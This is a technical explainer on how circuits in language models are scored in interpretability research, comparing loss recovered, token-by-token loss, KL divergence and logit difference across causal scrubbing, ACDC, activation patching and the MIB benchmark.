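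One reason the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives for preferring resampling to zero or mean ablation is that mean ablation can change the loss even when the ablated component is irrelevant on the chosen data. For example, fixing such a component at its average might push the model's numerical output upwards. This increases the loss if the model usually guesses too high on that data, making the component look useful, and reduces the loss if the model usually guesses too low, making the component look harmful.

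In another example, a model normally relies on one component but has a backup that takes over when the component outputs zero. Zero ablation triggers the backup, so the component looks irrelevant. Resampling the component's output doesn't trigger the backup and gives the model wrong information, so the loss rises. Li and Janson would count part of that rise as spoofing, because resampling inserts misleading information as well as removing the original information.

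### The percentage of loss recovered

The percentage of loss recovered is the usual baseline-corrected score, with average loss as the target quantity. It is 0% if the scrubbed model's loss equals the baseline's and 100% if it equals the full model's.

The appendix uses the randomised loss as its default baseline. This is the loss after shuffling the model's predictions so that each one is scored against the next token of an unrelated text. It corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated.

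The randomised loss is higher than the loss of a sensible uninformed guess because it includes confident wrong predictions. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers and always gives the right one a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.105, and its randomised loss is 1.204. A scrubbed model that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so it recovers 46% of the loss although its output doesn't depend on the input. Similarly, in a balanced-parentheses classifier, an explanation that recovered 72% of the loss did worse than a constant guess.

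The appendix calls the score an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and warns that it means little as a fraction.

For the induction heads, Redwood Research used a narrower baseline, resampling only the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so every percentage in the experiment is a share of 0.053, the amount by which these two heads reduce the loss.

### Choosing the text

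The texts were 300-token extracts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the model had not seen them in training. The researchers measured the loss only where the current token was on a list of tokens for which induction tends to help.

The list comes from comparing two simple ways of predicting the next token B from the current token A. The first uses only how often B follows A in general. The second adjusts those frequencies using the current text, making B more likely for each earlier A that was followed by B and less likely for each earlier A that was followed by something else. A token A went on the list if the second method's average loss was lower by at least a small threshold.

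The filter selects positions by their current token, regardless of the next one, so the test includes positions where induction predicts the wrong token. Without the filter, the same hypotheses recover a smaller share of the loss.

### From 35% to 89%

For the textbook hypothesis, the researchers kept only these inputs to the induction heads:

- for the queries, the current token
- for the keys, what head 0.0 copies from the previous token
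- for the values, the token to be copied

They resampled everything else that reaches the heads from the first layer, testing the queries, keys and values separately and then together. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered, and the text below describes how each refinement differs from the one before it.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
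| Refinement 1: other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2: last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Refinement 3: four first-layer heads in full | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refinement 4: simplified first-layer heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Refinement 5: exceptions for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 35% did not surprise the researchers. Before publishing it, they had asked some of the people who did the original work on induction heads to guess the figure, and the guesses were roughly right.

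Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so the induction heads can receive information about a token both directly and as transformed by those heads. Refinement 1 includes this second route but takes the first-layer attention weights from other texts.

Refinement 2 lets the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. Matching both "D" and "urs" in an earlier passage is better evidence that "ley" comes next than matching "urs" alone.

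Refinement 3 runs four first-layer heads unchanged. Three of them, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In a text about American politics, for example, head 0.2 attends from one "Democratic" to all the others. The earlier refinements lost this information because attention weights from another text would point to the wrong positions.

The researchers were satisfied with 91% but wanted a more specific hypothesis. A head in the first layer reads only the tokens, so attending to another copy of a token gives the same output as attending to the token itself. Refinement 4 therefore treats heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they always attended to the current token and resamples any difference from that. It goes back to refinement 2 for the keys. These changes lowered the score to 86% but made the explanation simpler.

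The introduction to the experiment gives the final result as 89%, the score of refinement 5 in the appendix. Refinement 5 starts from refinement 4 and adds exceptions to the rule that head 0.0 attends to the previous token. For example, the tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and the head skips both to attend from "ve" to "I". The head also behaves differently after "a" or "an", and at a full stop or the word "to". The researchers divided positions into typical and atypical, and resampled the head's attention weights from texts with the same type at that position. They acknowledge that this classification is only partly right, since the exceptions differ from one another.

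The score alone cannot show which hypothesis is best. A hypothesis that every activation matters would recover 100% of the loss without explaining anything, just as a circuit containing the whole model would. Refinement 3 scores higher than refinement 5 partly because it resamples less.

### The same 0.053 with a larger baseline

A different baseline would have made all these explanations look nearly perfect. If the loss gap between the baseline and the full model were G instead of 0.053, the score would become

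new score = 100 − (100 − old score) × 0.053 / G

The table applies this to gaps ten and a hundred times as large. Neither is a measured value.

| Loss gap | Induction heads resampled entirely | Textbook hypothesis | Refinement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.053 | 0% | 35% | 86% |
| 0.53 | 90% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| 5.3 | 99% | 99.35% | 99.86% |

The losses are the same in every row. With a gap of 5.3, resampling the two induction heads completely would still recover 99% of the loss, because the score would include the contribution of every part of the model that the test leaves intact. The randomised baseline would produce this kind of larger gap. The narrow baseline suits measuring how well a hypothesis explains the two heads, but the 89% then does not measure how much of the whole model's performance anyone understands.

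Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a model is usually right and very confident, replacing its whole input makes the loss extremely high, so even a poor hypothesis recovers nearly 100% of the loss. They suggest setting the baseline to the loss of a uniform guess or of a guess based on how common each answer is.

### Scoring the same heads token by token

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested explanations of the same two heads in the same type of model the following year. Their method generalises the path patching that Wang and colleagues used on names, and is a simpler relative of causal scrubbing in which each path through the model either matters or doesn't. They also used the loss on the actual next token, but compared the two models at every token before averaging. With L for the loss at one token,

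proportion explained = 100 × (1 − average |L(patched) − L(full model)| / average |L(heads resampled) − L(full model)|)

The measure prevents an increase in loss at one token from cancelling a decrease at another. Across the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, resampling the two heads changed the loss by 0.702 on average.

| Hypothesis | Average loss, filtered text | Token-by-token loss, all text |
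|---|---|---|
| Textbook: values | 90% | 64.1% |
| Textbook: keys | 79% | 53.3% |
| Textbook: queries | 51% | 48.7% |
| Textbook: all together | 35% | 28.2% |
| Adding other first-layer heads | 62% | 48.6% |
| Adding a longer context | 76% | 55.2% |

The first column of percentages comes from Redwood Research's experiment. The hypotheses in each row are similar but not always identical. For the values, the two studies tested the same claim, and the score fell from 90% to 64%. For the keys, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not restrict what head 0.0 could attend to, which should have made a high score easier to reach, but their score was 26 points lower. The difference must come mostly from the test. Both the text and the way of comparing losses changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

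A separate comparison shows how much the choice of text can affect the score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored the hypothesis with the longer context on all text, on positions chosen with Redwood Research's filter, and on positions where the next token had appeared earlier in the text and was not one of the 200 most common tokens. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Text | Loss change with the hypothesis | Loss change with the heads resampled | Proportion explained |
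|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.244 | 0.432 | 44% |
| Tokens where induction tends to help | 0.219 | 0.907 | 76% |
| Repeated tokens | 0.777 | 1.444 | 46% |

The hypothesis's error falls only slightly between the first two rows, from 0.244 to 0.219. The score rises from 44% to 76% mainly because the heads have a larger effect on the filtered text, which more than doubles the denominator. On the repeated tokens, the error grows almost as fast as the denominator, so a larger denominator does not guarantee a better score.

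The 44% does not match the 55.2% for the same hypothesis in the earlier table. The baseline is also lower, at 0.432 instead of 0.702. This may be because the comparison covers only head 1.5, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were examining at that point.

The 0.907 also cannot be on the same scale as Redwood Research's 0.053. Because losses are never negative, the average absolute change in loss between two models cannot exceed the sum of their average losses, which in Redwood Research's experiment is 0.160 + 0.213 = 0.373. Perhaps Redwood Research divided the total loss by the total number of tokens, including those the filter had removed. That would shrink the losses by a constant factor but leave the percentages unchanged.

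### What the average hides

Comparing losses token by token also helped Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find what the explanation was missing. They marked each token in a news article according to whether its loss rose or fell when they patched head 1.5. The article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", induction leads the full model to predict "Folk". The patched model does less induction, so its loss on "Jazz" is lower.

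In an average loss, this improvement would offset an increase in loss elsewhere and make the explanation look more accurate than it is. The token-by-token score counts both changes as errors because the patched model differs from the full model in both cases.

The article also showed that the loss tended to rise on words such as "Bat" and "Newport" when they had appeared before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 does induction but also makes a token more likely simply because it has already appeared, which they call parroting. When they added the paths needed for parroting, the proportion explained rose from 55.2% to 73.5%.

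### Comparing the whole distribution

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose next-token loss because they hoped fewer paths would matter for the probability of the actual next token than for the full distribution. A path that only moves probability between other tokens counts as irrelevant, even if it would help on other text.

Conmy and colleagues used the KL divergence from the full model to search the same model for an induction circuit. They used 40 sequences of 300 tokens and measured the KL only at the second B in each pattern of the form A, B, ..., A, B. In one example, the search found heads 1.5, 1.6 and 0.0, the same three heads researchers had picked out by hand. When Conmy and colleagues measured the circuits' loss instead of their KL, the graphs looked very similar.

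This agreement between KL and loss may depend on the positions they chose. At the second B, induction always gives the right answer, so doing less induction cannot lower a circuit's loss as it can in cases like "Newport Jazz". When a circuit does less induction, its loss and KL will therefore usually rise together. Redwood Research's filter did not depend on the next token, so its test contained cases where the two measures could move in opposite directions.

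None of the three studies used a logit difference. After "Mrs. Durs", a researcher could compare the logit of "ley" with that of the token the model would favour without its induction heads, but the comparison token would change from one position to the next.

### The dispute over average loss

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* considers comparing the full distribution of the model's behaviour instead of its average loss, but rejects this because a hypothesis would then also have to explain noise. For example, a randomly initialised model has learned nothing, but its outputs still vary from input to input, and a test that compared every output would require an explanation of that variation.

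A commenter on the appendix objected that two very different functions can have the same average loss. Suppose a network has learned y = sin(x) almost perfectly, and researchers test it on an unusual subset of the data where y is always 0. Over a full cycle, its mean squared error is 0.5. If scrubbing changes the network's function to cos(x), the error is still 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the mean squared distance between sin(x) and cos(x) is 1, twice the error of either function.

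One of the researchers replied that the choice of measure is part of the question. To explain why the network matches sin(x), a researcher should measure its distance from sin(x). A researcher who measures the error against y = 0 is asking why the network does as badly as it does on this data, and cos(x) does exactly as badly. The commenter answered that nobody knows in advance which function a real network computes. A researcher can still compare the scrubbed outputs with the original ones and prefer hypotheses that give both similar outputs and a low loss.

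The researcher also argued that similar outputs do not guarantee a correct explanation either. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components, a circuit with a single sin(x) component reproduces the output exactly but misses the other two. Average loss has the same limit, since the single component would also recover 100% of the loss. The researcher agreed that comparing outputs would accept fewer false explanations. The remaining argument for average loss is that it measures something people care about and does not penalise a hypothesis for failing to explain noise.

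The problem in the sine example can also occur with language models. In this invented case, the vocabulary has three tokens, X, Y and Z, and X is the next token in both texts. Each cell under a text gives the probabilities of X, Y and Z in that order.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Rise in average loss | Average absolute change in loss | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | – | – | – |
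| Circuit 1 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Circuit 1 swaps the model's predictions for the two texts. Its average loss is unchanged, so it recovers 100% of the loss, but the token-by-token comparison shows the error. Circuit 2 gives X the right probability each time but swaps the probabilities of Y and Z, so only the KL divergence shows a difference.

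The rise in average loss would equal the KL if the next tokens followed the full model's predicted frequencies. They do not, so the average loss can hide these errors.

### Looking at individual examples

Researchers who later wrote about the pitfalls of causal scrubbing traced the problem mainly to averaging. They said that looking at the loss on individual examples would fix it, and noted that Redwood Research had begun to do this. The token-by-token score in the path patching study applies the same idea, and the study's lead researcher, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, had also worked on causal scrubbing.

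In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that individual losses still leave out too much because they compare each network with the text, and suggested using KL divergence to compare the two networks' outputs directly. The researchers agreed that this would be an improvement but thought that errors could still cancel in the average. KL values are never negative, so they cannot cancel, but their average can still hide a few large errors.

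Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures that do not allow cancellation, such as average KL, but they describe a case where cancellation helps. A researcher who wants to find where a model stores facts about animals might use prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. The model's answer also depends on how common each animal's name is. If the prompts also ask each question with "smaller" in place of "bigger", this dependence helps on one version and hurts on the other. The two effects cancel in the average loss, so the parts of the model that cause them count as irrelevant, as the researcher intended. A token-by-token score would require the circuit to include those parts.

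## Searching for a circuit with either target

In most of the cases so far, people had chosen a circuit before anyone compared the targets. When a search algorithm finds the circuit, the target determines which connections the circuit contains. Conmy and colleagues ran the same search with KL divergence and with each task's own metric as the target. On the name and year tasks, the circuits found with KL agreed much better with the hand-made ones. KL had no such consistent advantage with two other search algorithms. The field's main benchmark now scores circuits by logit difference.

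### How ACDC works

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, a target quantity and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output:

1. Treat the whole model as the circuit, and store every activation from a run on the corrupted prompts.
2. Pick one edge that feeds the output, and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
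3. Measure the target again. If it has worsened by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the other edges into the output in the same way, then move to earlier components until the search reaches the input.

With KL as the target, the search deletes an edge if

KL(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(model ‖ circuit with the edge) < τ

Deleted edges keep their corrupted values, so each test starts from the damage done by earlier deletions. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. At a threshold of 0.0575, a hundred deletions that each add 0.01 nats would all pass and together add 1 nat.

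On the name task, a KL search with this threshold took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all of them in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The year-task search, one of the headline results, used the probability difference instead of KL. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in the hand-made circuit.

### Overlap with the hand-made circuits

A single threshold can make a method look better or worse than it is, so Conmy and colleagues tested many. At each one they calculated the share of the hand-made circuit's edges that the search kept (the true positive rate) and the share of all other edges that it kept (the false positive rate). Plotting the first rate against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if the search can find every edge of the hand-made circuit without adding any others,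 and about 0.5 if it picks edges at random.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two older methods, adapted to the same task. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) estimates each component's importance from a gradient and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The table gives the AUC for each method with each target. The task metric is the logit difference for names and docstrings and the probability difference for years.

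| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | SP, KL | SP, task metric | HISP, KL | HISP, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstrings | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

ACDC with KL has the highest AUC on every task, but KL beats the task metric in only four of the nine pairs of method and task, three of them with ACDC. HISP does slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks. One reason may be that HISP measures the gradient in the intact model, where KL is at its minimum of zero. A small change to any component then has no first-order effect on KL, so the gradient carries little or no information about that component's importance.

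The AUC of 0.461 looks worse than random, yet the 68-edge search that found only correct edges used the same target. How Conmy and colleagues drew the curves may explain part of this. They assumed the worst case between thresholds, so the curve stays flat until the next measured point. The 68 edges are 26% of the 262 in the hand-made circuit, so if that search were the only point on the curve, the AUC would be 0.26 even though the search included no wrong edges. A low AUC can therefore mean that a search finds few of the circuit's edges, as well as that it includes wrong ones.

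The task metric also does less badly when the search is scored on which components it finds, ignoring the connections between them. ACDC's AUC with the task metric then rises to 0.777 on names and 0.766 on years, compared with 0.880 and 0.890 with KL.

Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC does better on the docstring task with the task metric, and elsewhere they name docstrings as the exception to KL's good performance. But in their table, KL scores higher, 0.982 to 0.972. The task metric scores higher, 0.929 to 0.906, when they replace activations with zeros instead of corrupted values. Both gaps are small, so the docstring task gives little reason to prefer either target.

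The replacement values mattered about as much as the target. On the name task, ACDC's AUC was 0.869 with KL and corrupted activations. Switching from corrupted activations to zeros lowered it to 0.539, and switching instead from KL to the logit difference lowered it to 0.589.

AUC also uses the hand-made circuit as ground truth. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The docstring circuit used to compute the 0.982 has a mean logit difference of −1.6 when it runs alone, so a search can match a circuit almost perfectly even though that circuit fails at the task.

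### Over-optimisation

When the target is the logit difference, a drop counts as worse and a rise as an improvement. The search therefore deletes any edge whose removal raises the logit difference, whatever the threshold. As these deletions accumulate, the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right answer can end up far larger than the model's.

On the name task, Conmy and colleagues found small circuits with logit differences above 15, while the full model's was 4.11. A logit difference of 4.11 makes the right name about 61 times as likely as the wrong one, and a difference of 15 makes it more than three million times as likely. Circuits that kept many edges did not reach logit differences that high.

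The searches were also run on a control network with shuffled weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. On that network, the task metric barely changed with the number of edges. This suggests that the search gets large logit differences by exploiting parts of the trained model and can't create them in an arbitrary network.

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL mainly to avoid over-optimisation. Any departure from the model's distribution raises KL, so a KL search does not reward a circuit for outperforming the model. The researchers call KL the least flawed of the metrics they tried, but say the tasks differ too much to draw general conclusions about the best method.

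The KL penalty for an overshoot depends on which logit moves. Suppose the right name has a probability of 49% and the logit difference rises from 4.11 to 15. If the whole rise comes from the right name's logit, the KL is about 4.8 nats. If it comes from the wrong name's logit falling, the KL is only 0.08 nats, because the wrong name already had a probability of less than 1%. At a threshold of 0.0575, a KL search could accept that second change over two steps.

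### Heads that lower the right answer

The name circuit contains two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the correct name. Removing them raises the logit difference, so a search that maximises this difference should delete them. Conmy and colleagues' logit-difference searches did not find them at any threshold.

The KL search with a threshold of 0.0575 missed them too. They appeared when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, which kept 443 of 32,923 edges. That is fewer than the 1,041 edges in the hand-made circuit, but the search also kept heads that Wang and colleagues had not described, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues consider this result better than the logit-difference result but far from ideal.

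A rough calculation shows why the threshold has to be so low. Suppose the right name has a probability of 50%, close to the model's average on this task, and deleting an edge raises its logit by δ without changing the others. For small δ, the KL is about δ² / 8. With a threshold of 0.0575, the search deletes the edge if δ is below about 0.68. With a threshold of 0.00398, it deletes the edge if δ is below about 0.18. Halving an edge's effect cuts its KL to a quarter, so a KL search easily discards components with moderate effects, whether helpful or harmful.

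Deleting a negative head can also change what happens to the helpful ones. ACDC tests later layers first, so it tests the edges from both negative heads into the output before those from the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. As an invented example, suppose the search deletes a negative edge worth 0.6 logits, which raises the KL to 0.044 nats, and then tests a helpful edge worth 1 logit. In the intact model, removing the helpful edge would have raised the KL by 0.12 nats, and the search would have kept it. Now removing it brings the right name's logit closer to its original value and lowers the KL to 0.020 nats, so the search deletes it as well. A KL search can therefore lose a helpful component and a harmful one together because the errors from removing them partly cancel.

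### Matching the model's value

An obvious fix for over-optimisation is to ask the search to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. Conmy and colleagues tried replacing the deletion rule with

|m(circuit without the edge) − m(model)| − |m(circuit with the edge) − m(model)| < τ

where m is the logit difference. An edge now goes if its removal brings the circuit closer to the model, or takes it only slightly further away. For KL this rule changes nothing, because the model's KL from itself is zero and every circuit's KL is at or above that.

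They found the rule unstable for the logit difference, because whether the search keeps an edge depends on whether the circuit's value is above or below the model's when the search tests that edge. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5, the threshold is 0.1, removing a negative edge adds 0.5, and removing a helpful edge subtracts 0.5.

| Circuit's logit difference before the test | Negative edge | Helpful edge |
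|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Deleted (moves to 3.5) | Kept (would move to 2.5) |
| 4.0 | Kept (would move to 4.5) | Deleted (moves to 3.5) |

A different testing order could therefore produce a different circuit from the same model and prompts. Conmy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run in which the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, sometimes below the full model's value and sometimes above it. That run used an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference, so it shows that a circuit can cross the model's value during a search, but not how badly a search that tries to match that value performs.

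They also tried deleting an edge only if its removal changes the logit difference by less than τ in either direction. This rule should protect negative heads, since removing one changes the value as much as removing an equally strong helpful head. On the name task, however, the circuits it found overlapped less with the hand-made circuit than those found with KL, or even with ordinary maximisation.

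Matching the average logit difference would let overshoots on some prompts cancel undershoots on others. Comparing the logit differences prompt by prompt would prevent this, but it would still ignore every token except the two names.

### Patching heads one at a time

ACDC's results depend on the search order and the threshold as well as the target. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda isolated the target's effect by testing attention heads individually. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one head's activation from the original prompt and recorded how far the output recovered. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

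The probability of the right answer is a poor measure for finding negative heads because corrupting the prompt can leave it little room to fall. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, the probability was already down to 0.03, so restoring a negative head could lower it by at most 0.03. The cut-off for detecting a head was −0.027, so head 11.10, with an effect of −0.022, went undetected. When the researchers corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the probability was 0.13 and they found both negative heads. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability was 0.0005 and they found neither. The logit difference still revealed both, because a logit can keep falling after the probability has almost reached zero.

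The next table compares the three measures on the tasks from the earlier sections. In each case the researchers corrupted the prompt by replacing words or numbers rather than by adding noise. "Negative" marks heads whose restored activation made the output worse.

| Task and corruption | Probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, repeated name swapped for the other | One negative head | Both negative heads | Both negative heads |
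| Names, first mentions replaced by random names | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and both negative heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Years, start year ending in 01 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.7 (negative) |
| Docstrings, right argument replaced in the definition | 3.0, 3.6 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

For the name prompts with the repeated name swapped, the table lists only negative heads. On these prompts, the researchers found at most one of the three name movers with any of the three measures, so they would have missed much of the circuit whichever measure they chose. When they changed which names they corrupted, they found all three with the logit difference and KL.

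KL does not consistently find negative heads. On the name prompts with replaced first mentions, it missed both negative heads, which the logit difference found. On the year task, only KL picked out head 10.7 as negative, and this head is also a negative name mover on the name task. Zhang and Nanda do not explain why KL behaves differently in the two cases.

The logit difference found the most heads on the docstring task and tied with KL on the year task, with five each. Finding more heads is not always better, but head 0.5 belongs to the eight-head docstring circuit, and only the logit difference detected it. The researchers recommend the logit difference, call KL reasonable for finding circuits and advise against probability. Their advice applies to searches for individual heads, where over-optimisation cannot build up over thousands of deletions as it can in ACDC. This may be why Conmy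 and colleagues, who worked on the same tasks in the same year, made the opposite recommendation.

### The benchmark's two scores

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 and adopted the logit difference based on Zhang and Nanda's experiments. They note in a footnote that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task. They let users choose between maximising and matching by reporting two scores, both computed from the baseline-corrected score f across circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, where higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

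The leading methods on the benchmark include edge attribution patching, or EAP, which estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients instead of testing edges one by one as ACDC does. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and original inputs. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one version of EAP-IG has these scores:

| Task and model | CMD | CPR | Lowest CMD that this CPR allows |
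|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 3.20 | 2.20 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The last column follows from the definitions, since if the average of f is 1.85, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85. On the name task, the two published scores therefore cannot describe the same circuits. The scores probably use different selections from the same list of edges, with the most positive effects chosen for CPR and the largest effects of either sign for CMD. One circuit performs well and the other matches the model closely, but neither does both, so the two columns should not be read as describing a single circuit.

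A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' logit difference, measured above the baseline, is more than three times the model's. Conmy and colleagues would call this over-optimisation, but it counts as success under CPR. On arithmetic the two scores barely conflict, which suggests that the method found few edges that work strongly against the right answer.

Neither score depends much on small circuits. Each measured size is weighted by the interval it covers, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges get only a tenth of the weight. In GPT-2 small, 10% is about 3,200 edges, three times as many as in the hand-made name circuit. If f differed from 1 by 0.3 on average below that size and equalled 1 above it, the CMD would be only 0.03.

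Low CMD is also weak evidence that a method has found the right edges. The benchmark includes a model trained to solve the name task with a known circuit, so an AUC can measure the overlap with the true edges. On that model, EAP-IG had an AUC of 0.71, lower than the 0.78 for plain EAP with mean ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG did better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for EAP with mean ablation. Because these results come from different models, they cannot show that CMD misleads within either one, but the methods' ranking on one measure did not predict their ranking on the other.

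Researchers disagree about how CMD treats negative components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method that correctly finds negative components will include them because their effects are strong, and that including them lowers f and so worsens CMD. The paper therefore puts its CMD results in the appendix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by contrast, reports CMD for Llama 3.1.

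The objection holds for small circuits in which the negative components outweigh the helpful ones. But leaving out the negative components can push f above 1, which CMD also penalises. A low CMD requires the right balance between the two, and researchers can tune that balance. One entry in the shared task chose a fixed proportion of its edges for their positive effects and the rest by the absolute size of their effects. It also discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Its CMD was 0.02 on names in GPT-2 small but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP had 0.09. Tuning the proportion can make the circuit's average logit difference match the model's, but this doesn't show that the model uses those edges.

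### Unstable circuits

A search can also return different circuits for the same target. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), examines this in EAP-IG, with logit or probability differences as the target. They ran the search on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task and measured how many edges the resulting circuits shared. With a new way of scoring edges, the circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and matched the model's behaviour about as well.

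Rewording the prompts had a more serious effect. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a verb that fits a singular or plural subject, fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The circuits for names and years depended on the template in a similar way. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since a task can be phrased in countless ways.

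This complicates the overlap results for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues searched for the name circuit on 50 prompts from a single template and compared the result with a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found using fifteen templates. The difference in prompts could explain part of the disagreement between the circuits, whichever target the search used. It is less likely to explain the gap between 0.869 and 0.589, because the mismatch was the same for both targets.

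*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid the dependence on wording by searching without corrupted prompts. It computes the gradient of the task's loss on several paraphrases of each prompt and ranks components by the part of the gradient that the paraphrases share. In GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads for the name task all belong to the known circuit. The paper uses the logit difference as its example of a metric for judging the finished ranking, so one quantity can guide a search and another can score its result.

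Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, as Miller and colleagues had found for the name circuit. Wu and colleagues measured how far each prompt's baseline-corrected score was from 1, so 0 is a perfect match. On one subject–verb prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had a distance of 0.27, but adding more edges raised it to about 80. Even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, some prompts scored far worse than the rest.

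They attribute most of these extreme values to division by a small number. The score divides by how much the model's own output changes between the corrupted and original prompts, and the worst scores came from prompts where that change was close to zero. The undivided gap between circuit and model instead tended to be larger on prompts where the model's output changed more.

Circuits of the same size recover a smaller fraction of a weak response than of a strong one, and division alone does not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues found that as the response grows, the contributions of the most important edges grow more than those of the others. A weak response is therefore spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures less of it.

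They consider this variation largely harmless and suggest that average scores should be more lenient towards prompts with weak responses. That is reasonable for explaining the model's clear preferences, but less so for a task such as docstrings, where the model often has almost no preference between answers and a small gap can change which one it gives. On a very few prompts, the model's own response was negative, meaning it favoured the wrong answer.

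## Circuits tested on the prompts a model gets wrong

GPT-2 small gets nearly every name prompt right, so a circuit can match its average score without reproducing any of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored circuits separately on the prompts a model gets right and the prompts it gets wrong. In one test, the 26-head name circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong.

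### Choice, margin and agreement

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues fix a set of candidate answers, each a single token. The model's choice is the candidate with the highest logit, even if some token outside the set has a higher one. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other candidates, which is how Heimersheim and Janiak defined the logit difference for docstrings. The model is wrong when the margin is negative. On the name task, the candidates are the two names in the prompt, so the margin is the ordinary logit difference. The docstring task has 14 candidates.

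The behaviour to explain is which candidate the model chooses. A circuit scores 1 on a prompt if it chooses the same candidate as the model, and 0 otherwise. Correct agreement is the average score over prompts the model gets right, and error agreement is the average over prompts it gets wrong. The right answer only determines which group a prompt belongs to. When the model is wrong, the circuit scores 1 only if it chooses the same wrong candidate, so a right answer scores 0.

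Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, had already measured choice agreement, which they call exact match, but over all prompts together. One of their circuits uses 1,041 of the 3.9 million edges in CodeLlama-13B to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit was right on 79.25% of prompts and the model on 82%, and their answers matched on 90%. If both always answered "True" or "False", the circuit must have agreed with the model on about 92% of the prompts the model got right and 80% of those it got wrong. For a second circuit, found with prompts that included worked examples, the same calculation gives 94% and 69%.

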